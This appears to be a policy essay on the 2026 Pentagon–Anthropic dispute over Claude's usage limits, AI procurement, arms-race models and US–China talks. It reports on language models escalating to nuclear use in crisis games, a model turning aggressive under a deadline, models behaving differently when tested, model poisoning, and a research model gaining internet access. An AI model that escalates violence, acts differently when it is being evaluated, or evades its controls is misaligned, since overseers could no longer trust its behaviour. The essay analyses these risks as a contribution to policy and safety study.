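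On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Alternatively, he might use the 1950 Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

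The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He formalised the designation on 3 March under two laws. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

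OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement banned domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, and that the Pentagon's laws and policies already reflected both principles. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". After the message leaked, Amodei (2026) apologised for its tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War*.

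According to Altman, OpenAI and Anthropic cared about the same dangers but differed on who could change the limits. Anthropic wanted a limit in its contract that would hold even if government policy changed. If OpenAI's limits only follow existing law and policy, the government can change them without OpenAI's consent. In June, Trump ordered Hegseth to revise the policy on autonomous weapons. Google and xAI also supply GenAI.mil, and Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

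### The order to remove Claude

Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order and one of the two designations on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed a financial risk to one company against the risk of courts managing how the Pentagon gets AI during a war, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. As a result, other agencies could use Claude, and defence contractors could use it except in their work for the Pentagon.

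The Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days from early March, until about 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. In mid-July the Air Force wrote to many of the largest military contractors, telling them to remove Anthropic's products from their software for weapons and control systems by that date or risk losing all their Pentagon business. Within a month, the contractors learned that they could ignore the instruction for now, according to a New York Times report carried by ChinaTechNews.

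Officials let the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, keep using Anthropic's products despite the ban. The agency's leaders argued that without the Mythos model, it would be much harder to find and fix weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems. American forces also used Claude in the war on Iran after the ban. Hegseth had ended the relationship with a post on social media and allowed six months to replace the software, but replacing it took longer.

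### Why two courts disagreed

In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, denied it a fair hearing and misused a law aimed at saboteurs. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on the other designation, with Judge Gregory Katsas writing for the majority. The rulings differ mostly because the two laws are worded differently. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* compares the wording.

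| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Does a bad motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
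| Result | The designation and the wider ban are unlawful | The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and contracts |

Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task. He accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but held that they made no difference under the 2018 law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress was worried about threats such as foreign sabotage, and that contractors would now have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

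The judges also emphasised different facts about who controls a model. Judge Lin found that Anthropic can't see, change or switch off Claude once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The model doesn't change by itself. Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. On 17 March Michael had warned the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from new versions, and government lawyers eventually described the threat as "model poisoning".

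Katsas was more concerned with how Claude is trained. Refusals built into Claude had already stopped government users from completing some tasks, so a defence system that relied on it might "fail to engage" when needed. Lin described one such case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude instead of the government one. Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem.

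The two judges' points can both be true. A company that trains a refusal into a model doesn't need an off switch, because every copy of the model will refuse. The Pentagon can test for refusals, but it can't test every situation that might arise in a war. That problem applies to every supplier, and the government conceded in Lin's court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other company's "black box" model. The government's case there rested on whether it could trust Anthropic.

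On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant a rehearing, because it has overturned panels that sided with the president's administration in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse wrote.

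Michael told CNBC the same day that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk, and that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for "war activities". He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out managing battles and developing weapons. That doesn't match the court record, in which Anthropic had offered to drop every restriction except its two limits, so he may have been describing older terms.

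### The argument for the Pentagon

Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company that reserves the right to forbid lawful operations takes a share of a decision that belongs to the president and Congress. In a democracy, he argues, voters choose the people who command the armed forces, and they did not elect Amodei. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he objects to a supplier that the forces can't do without keeping control over lawful uses, because commanders then can't be sure what their equipment will do.

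Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so an officer can't spend that time trying to reach an executive. Amodei has denied wanting any part in operational decisions, and the exception may have been meant to help, but a limit that needs exceptions in an emergency is poorly suited to a weapon.

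A private owner has limited a military operation before. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite network near Crimea for an attack on Russian warships. He could do this because his company runs the network. Anthropic doesn't run Claude on the Pentagon's systems, but the episode gives officials good reason to ask how much control an AI supplier has.

Hegseth threatened to call Anthropic both a danger to national security and essential to it. The two threats are less contradictory than Anthropic's supporters suggest, because a supplier is most dangerous when the armed forces need it but can't rely on it. That danger can justify keeping Claude out of weapons and out of contractors' software that goes into them, but not Hegseth's order that even a company selling boots to the Army must stop using Claude in its accounts department. No court has upheld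 that order.

### The argument for the limits

Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). It said that today's models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. It also said that mass surveillance of Americans violates their fundamental rights. The company said that, as far as it knew, neither limit had affected any government mission.

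The reliability argument is strongest where the company knows more than its customer. An engine maker knows the temperature at which its turbine blades fail, and a pilot would be foolish to ignore its warning. But the maker normally lets the air force decide whether to exceed that limit in an emergency, whereas Anthropic wanted to forbid the use as well as warn against it. The argument should also weaken as models improve, so it supports a temporary limit, or one that ends when a model passes agreed tests.

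The argument against surveillance would hold even if AI were perfectly reliable, because a model that never made a mistake would be even better at watching people. Amodei told Michael that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never considered. Agencies already buy personal data, and with AI to search it, "lawful" surveillance covers more than it did when Congress wrote the laws. In February, according to the radio station WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice, and the two sides were fighting mainly over who sets the rule.

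A third argument is that the government's action could weaken the American lead in AI. Horowitz asked how the United States would benefit from losing the talent and technology of one of the world's leading AI companies. Other firms will also take note. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it, and trade associations told the court that their members feared the same treatment. In a letter published by the Foundation for American Innovation, leaders in defence, business and technology called the use of this law against an American company a "category error". Retired officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting for themselves filed briefs for Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

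Investors' enthusiasm in November suggests that the dispute did Anthropic little lasting damage. But Lin's injunction had blocked the harshest measures since March, so the company's success doesn't show what effect those measures would have had. A smaller firm without the money for two lawsuits might have given in, or avoided defence work from the start.

Neither side's argument settles who should decide how the government may use AI. Amodei can't reasonably claim to speak for the public, and the Pentagon's lawyers shouldn't be the only people who decide what "lawful" means for their own department. Nguyen wants Congress to decide. A law against AI-assisted mass surveillance would bind every supplier and every agency, and companies would have much less reason to write their own restrictions.

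### A model that nobody else can switch off

In NSPM-11, the June memorandum on AI in national security, Trump ordered agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that the forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Nguyen summarises this as a ban on kill switches. The penalty of losing contracts also applies to subcontractors, so a developer can't avoid it by selling through a larger firm.

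The clause's effect depends on where the model runs. If an agency sends its questions to a company's data centre, the company can cut it off in seconds, and a contract can only penalise the company for doing so. The agency is much safer from this with a copy on computers it controls. According to Lin, the Pentagon already had such a copy of Claude, so for the system at the centre of the dispute, the clause mostly forbids something Anthropic couldn't do.

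The clause is less clear about refusals that a developer trains into a model before delivery. These refusals prevent some uses, so a strict official could call them a violation. But every developer trains its models to refuse something, and the government may want some of those refusals, for instance to stop a junior clerk from getting instructions for a nerve agent. The sensible reading is that a company must disclose what its model will refuse and get the government's approval. That would still require tests that can find refusals the company doesn't know about.

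The clause also doesn't require a company to keep selling. If a developer stops, the customer keeps a working model, but that model doesn't improve while others do. If American companies lead Chinese ones by eight months, a model that was the best in the world when its developer stopped selling will, after eight months, be no better than China's newest. A supplier that can't switch off its model therefore still has considerable power over a customer who wants to stay ahead.

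### Buying from several companies

Trump also ordered agencies to bring in the most advanced models "from multiple vendors". This works well for ordinary tasks, because if one supplier withdraws, staff can write their memos with another company's chatbot the next day. If each of four suppliers had a 10% chance of withdrawing during a crisis, and they decided independently, the chance of all four withdrawing would be 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000.

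But if only one of the four has a model that can do the job, the risk is still 10%. The NSA had access to other companies' models and still fought to keep Mythos. Michael expected other American companies to match it soon, so dependence on one supplier may last only months, though a war might begin in that time. Suppliers also may not decide independently of one another. The OpenAI and Google employees who backed Anthropic could pressure their own managers if the Pentagon asked for something they found intolerable.

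A second supplier is useful as a replacement only if the forces have it ready. Network approval takes months, and contractors also have to retest their own products with the new model. Keeping two models approved and working in every important system would cost more, but it would have made the July letter much easier to obey.

Competition also gives the government more control. When several companies can do the work, the Pentagon can give it to whichever accepts the fewest limits, as Hegseth told Amodei it would. Suppliers' contracts will therefore restrain the armed forces only when no competitor is good enough.

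### Models that companies keep to themselves

All these arrangements concern models that companies are willing to sell. By late 2026 the leading American laboratories also had stronger, unreleased models, so the best model on the market was no longer the best in the country. Hegseth's 30-day rule counts from public release, and in NSPM-11 Trump likewise told agencies to close the gap between what is "available to the public" and what their own staff can use.

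Suppose a company finishes a model in January, uses it for its own research and releases it in September. If the Pentagon installs it in October, officials will report a delay of one month, although the model is nine months old. By then the company may be using a much better one. The 30 days are counted from release, so they never begin if the company keeps the model to itself.

Officials may also not know that a model exists. Anthropic briefed senior officials from several agencies on Mythos before letting anyone outside the company use it, and announced the model on 7 April. At the time, the company was suing the government, which had officially labelled it a security risk. Anthropic could legally have said nothing about the model, which became the NSA's most valued hacking tool. In August the administration told the leading developers that it would review new models for dangers such as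 helping to make biological weapons or breaking into classified systems. A review that starts when a company prepares to release a model would miss any model the company does not plan to release.

Planners can't simply count the models that companies hold back as part of the country's military strength. The NSA could make good use of a model that Anthropic had held back because it was too good at hacking. But a company may also hold a model back because it doesn't reliably follow instructions, which would make it dangerous to the forces using it. Even a reliable model would lack security approval and trained users, and there may be too few chips to run it for an army. The government could try to take the model under the Defense Production Act, but it would still need the company's engineers to run and adapt it.

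For now, engineers at a few companies use more capable AI than their country's armed forces do. An agency could meet every deadline in Trump's memorandum without changing that.

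## Does competing for the lead make countries less safe?

Even if American forces got every new model on the day its developer finished it, the country could still end up less safe, because rivals respond, and they may hurry too, test less, or strike sooner in a crisis. The last of the five links is that pursuing the lead makes a country safer even after rivals respond.

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Minefields alarm neighbouring countries less than tank divisions do because they can't be used to invade. AI is more like tanks, since it can be used for both defence and attack. When the NSA uses Mythos to find flaws in American networks, Chinese officials can't see whether it is also looking for flaws in theirs, and the agency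 has reportedly tested the model for that as well. China's sensible response is to get a similar model, which American officials can then cite as a reason to go faster.

Rivalry also leaves less time for testing. Hegseth told his staff to accept "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed. In May 2025 he had already ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from 94 people to about 45. Congress created the office in 1983 to oversee the armed services' weapons tests. Hegseth said that much of its work was redundant and that the cuts would save about $300 million a year. The services still run their own tests, but Congress wanted independent oversight because a service that wants a new system has a reason to judge it kindly.

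On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, but Kane and Chaudhry write that there was no matching increase in its capacity to evaluate their models. They also point out that Trump's June memorandum requires AI to be reliable but neither names an office to check reliability nor funds the checks. Skipping tests may not save time, because soldiers learn to distrust a model whose faults haven't been identified, and then work around it.

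### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) expresses the worry about cutting corners as a small mathematical model. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

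A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the hostility between teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *µ* is how much skill matters. Precautions lower a team's score by at most one point, so skill usually decides the race when *µ* is 10, but a reckless team can beat a much more skilled one when *µ* is 0.5.

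Suppose two teams, with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. They choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*, and each extra win is worth *s*, so it gains *εs*. But in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to fail, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/2. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = ½. At any higher level, each team gains by lowering its safety, so both end up at ½ and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team's expected payoff is then ¼, compared with ½ if they could agree to take full precautions.

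The general result for teams without information is *s* = *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solved a version in which each team knows only its own capability and another in which every team's capability is known to all. When capabilities are known to all, the most capable team always wins, and it chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, again up to 1, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses 0.3, because if it took any more care, the second team could overtake it and still have some chance of success.

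Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Hostility *e* | Importance of skill *µ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

More hostility raises the danger in all three versions, except where the danger is already at its maximum or minimum. Extra teams usually raise it too, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

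Teams are safest when they know neither their own position nor their rivals', since a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has a reason to cut corners. But if hostility is low, knowing everyone's position can be safer than knowing only one's own (see the second row). In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to the case where teams know no one's position, because nobody knew how hard AI would be. Public benchmarks have since moved it towards the case where teams know everyone's.

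That version also partly supports seeking a large lead, because a leader far enough ahead takes full precautions and the danger comes from close races. If that is right, a shrinking gap between American and Chinese models would increase the danger to both countries.

The model assumes that only the first AI matters, so a team that finishes second gets nothing from its own work. If a close second can still protect itself, teams have much less reason to skimp on safety. Safety also does nothing in the model except slow a team down. In a LessWrong discussion, *ai arms race*, a reader objected that developers may need some kinds of safety for their AI to be effective at all, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model. The objection applies well to faults that customers notice, such as ignoring instructions, but not to faults that appear only rarely or after years of use.

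Real companies can also learn from small accidents, whereas teams in the model choose once and never get a warning. But the model assumes that a team suffers all the harm from a disaster, and an executive who expects other people to bear most of it would take even more risk. Nobody can measure *µ* or *e* for the real competition, so the percentages aren't forecasts. The model is useful because it shows that teams can all choose sensibly and still produce an outcome that every one of them would want to avoid.

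### Language models in crisis games

Competition can also shorten the time leaders have to think. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles and reported the warning as a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. AI could give someone in his position more time by sorting the evidence faster, but only if commanders on both sides use that time to think rather than to act first.

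Researchers can partly test what AI systems would advise in a crisis. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, act as the leaders of rival countries, while another model described the consequences of their decisions. According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five tended to escalate at first. Peaceful actions were more common than hostile ones, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or even nuclear ones. A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in twelve newer models.

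Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a much more detailed game with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced an intention. They then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which didn't have to match what they had announced. Any action at the nuclear level had a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming a more extreme one.

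| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Games won against the other models | 67% | 33% | 50% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, smaller weapons meant for the battlefield, in 95% of games. Gemini chose all-out war once, while GPT-5.2 reached it only through accidents, after choosing slightly less extreme actions. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Nuclear threats and attacks mostly failed as deterrents, since the opponent backed down after only a quarter of them.

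GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it was restrained and lost every game to the other models. When it knew which turn the game would end on, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won six out of eight. Payne concludes that a model that looks safely restrained in one test may be dangerously aggressive in another. A ministry that tests a model only in calm conditions could therefore misjudge how it would behave in a crisis.

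The 95% figure is a poor guide to what the models would recommend in a real war. The game's rules rewarded escalation, so a model that escalated may simply have been playing well. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to how much more aggressive it was, and a large enough gain won the game. Even an all-out nuclear strike could win if the other side didn't launch one on the same turn. Some scenarios also included a warning to the aggressor that its opportunity might not come again.

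The rules don't explain everything, since GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns in one scenario without either side using a nuclear weapon. But Payne didn't have people play the same game, so nobody knows whether they would have been more careful. He acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that he couldn't fully separate the effect of deadlines from the effect of the scenarios that included them. The models are also old now. He adds that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. A more realistic danger is that they will influence the people who make those decisions.

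Payne cites a 2024 study in which Max Lamparth and colleagues gave national security experts and language models the same crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) avoids a game built around nuclear escalation by using exercises that people wrote to train other people, including one about a wildfire. Players pick from a fixed list of economic, security or political actions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) adds scenarios about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The title of a September paper, *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), points to a problem for all these experiments. If a model behaves differently when it is being tested, its behaviour in a laboratory game is weak evidence of how it would behave in a real crisis.

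### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false report that an analyst had written with AI. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode on 18 September in the CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

An analyst in Special Operations Command had given a chatbot classified intercepts and public information, including details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into an intelligence report, which circulated across the armed forces. Troops were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials re-examined the intelligence and found the mistake, according to The Indian Express'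 *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, which retells CNN's account.

CNN relied on four unnamed sources. One said the report "almost started a war", which is a guess about how China would have reacted. CNN couldn't establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, or what the ship was really carrying. A Pentagon official declined to discuss specific intelligence or operations and said the department was committed to rigorous verification, according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*.

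American intelligence agencies have made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of argument, inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but nobody was hurt. Diplomats had time to arrange an inspection, whereas in 2026 a boarding party was preparing to leave before anyone had checked the source.

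In an interview carried by The Western Journal's *More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*, Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, blamed the error on using a chatbot for a job that needed a specialised tool. He is probably right, but the mistake was predictable in a department that gives chatbots to three million people. Sources told CNN that the armed forces and intelligence agencies had no single set of rules for AI, and that similar errors had turned up elsewhere. Some intelligence officials also said the rapid adoption of AI was pressing analysts to produce reports faster.

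The link to competition with China is indirect. The analyst was not told to race, but fear of falling behind is one of the main reasons for adopting AI so quickly. Unlike at Minab, someone caught the error in time, through the kind of slow check that organisations are tempted to skip when they are in a hurry.

### The case for competing anyway

People who defend the competition can accept all these dangers and still think losing would be worse. Weak countries do get attacked. In the First Opium War of 1839–42, British steamships sailed up Chinese rivers and destroyed fleets of wooden junks, and Britain then imposed a treaty that gave it Hong Kong. Chinese leaders still quote the lesson that the backward get beaten. But the Qing empire was generations behind in guns and ships, so the war supports only the claim that falling far behind is dangerous.

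Defenders also doubt that rivals would match any restraint. In 1969 President Nixon ended America's biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then secretly built the largest such programme in history. Anyone who proposes a pause in AI has to explain why it would go better. But the United States lost little by giving up germ weapons, because its nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. A country would lose far more by giving up AI, though it might lose as little by giving up one dangerous use, such as letting software launch nuclear weapons.

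The students who defended American policy in the Belfer Center debate added that the matter was too urgent to wait for Congress to write proper laws, and that acting on an imperfect strategy was better than waiting for a perfect one. Their argument holds only if a decisive advantage is achievable.

Some people who worry about AI itself also want the United States to lead, because a country that is well ahead can stop to fix problems without being overtaken. The race model supports them on this point, but the leader has to be willing to stop. On 26 September 2026 Trump said that the United States was ahead of China by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", which is longer than most careful estimates. He treated that lead as a reason to keep going and, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

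Competition between American companies makes a national lead harder to use as well. If Anthropic is eight months ahead of the best Chinese laboratory but one month ahead of OpenAI, it can pause development for only a month before an American rival passes it. The country could use the other seven months only if its leading companies slowed down together, voluntarily or by law.

### Is China racing?

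Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the popular story of a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence is misleading, because there is little evidence that the Chinese government is pursuing superintelligence to dominate the world. He warned that American talk of a race gives companies an excuse to avoid regulation and could push China into the race that Americans fear.

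The Chinese government's emphasis on wide adoption fits much of this. But the government also wants China to lead the world in AI by 2030, and several Chinese companies openly aim to build AGI. Klare quotes Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, who wrote that Beijing "is already racing" to acquire hacking abilities like those of Mythos. China could be racing for a particular military capability without seeking to dominate the world through superintelligence.

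Whether talk of a race can cause one depends on what each side gains by winning. Suppose two countries each choose to develop AI carefully or to race, and a country values the results like this:

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country is careful | 4 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 | 2 |

If the country thinks its rival will race with probability *p*, being careful is worth 4(1 − *p*) on average, and racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*. Being careful is better as long as *p* is below one third. If alarming speeches raised *p* from 20% to 50%, racing would become the better choice, even if the rival had changed nothing. The rival might hear the same speeches and reason the same way.

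If racing against a careful rival were worth 5 instead of 3, because the winner could dominate, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and softer language wouldn't help. Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning is therefore strongest if the strong claim is false, since someone who believes that the leader will dominate has a reason to race even against a country that isn't racing.

A false belief about a rival can have lasting effects, as the missile gap did, but a government can also miss a real threat. If China started a secret programme to build superintelligence, American officials who had stopped looking for one would lose valuable time.

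### Talking to China

The two governments agreed on one limit in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side accepted inspections. The statement also doesn't say how much AI may advise the people who decide, so a president who had only five minutes to approve an AI system's recommendation would still formally be in control. The agreement is useful anyway, because neither leader has much to gain from handing the decision to a machine, and each would like to know that the other hasn't done so.

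Trump and Xi agreed to more communication about AI but not to further limits on it. They met in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September, with two more meetings planned for the year, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. In Washington they set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where China's State Council writes "AI". The next exchange was due in November. The two countries' armed forces were also due to sign a memorandum on crisis communications.

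The leaders' public aims were further apart. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi said at the White House that AI must remain "always under human control", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

A channel for incidents could help with a case like the Chinese ship, if American officials used it to ask about the cargo before sending troops. It could also let one side explain that an attack on a network came from an AI agent that had escaped its controls. But the channel only works if the other side answers, and in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. A country that had ordered a cyberattack could also use the channel to falsely blame a runaway agent.

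Wider talks have moved slowly. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations on autonomous weapons, and the secretary-general, António Guterres, had called for a binding treaty by 2026. The main negotiations in Geneva work by consensus, so any large military power can block a treaty. A separate series of summits on military AI has produced voluntary principles. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, backed one set in Seoul in 2024. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only about a third of the countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

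### Checking an agreement

A treaty limiting military AI would be harder to verify than one limiting missile silos, which Cold War inspectors could count. An AI model is a file, so a government could show inspectors a cautious model and load another after they left. Even if inspectors saw the model actually in use, they couldn't be sure how it would behave, because researchers can't reliably predict a model's behaviour in situations they haven't tested. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a scenario in which two countries sign an arms control treaty and then rely on their own AI models for military decisions. Neither could verify that the other's model wouldn't recommend a catastrophic escalation, so the paper concludes that nobody could realistically enforce the treaty.

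Some agreements between rivals, such as a hotline or human control of nuclear launches, need little checking because each side wants to keep them anyway. Others could limit things that inspectors can see, such as the largest data centres and their chips, so two governments could plausibly check a limit on the biggest training runs. They would find it much harder to check a ban on one military use of a model that millions of people also use for office work. A government could threaten to sabotage a rival's project instead of relying on inspection, but that brings its own risk of war.

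### The developers' pauses

In the autumn of 2026, two American companies paused some of their work without an agreement with China. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed with stricter controls, including a ban on live internet access during frontier training and a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds.

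On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

In December, the AI Futures Project's median estimate was that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 5–7% of the delay's length. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research in the meantime, and the delay doesn't apply to its competitors.

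If the estimate is roughly right, the delay can hardly endanger a lead of four months or more over China, so national security is a poor argument against pauses of this size. The delay by itself would also make almost no difference to when dangerous AI arrives, so its value depends on what Anthropic's engineers fix in those six weeks. Postponing dangerous capabilities by several months would require the other leading American companies to slow down too, which would shrink the American lead unless Chinese developers did the same.
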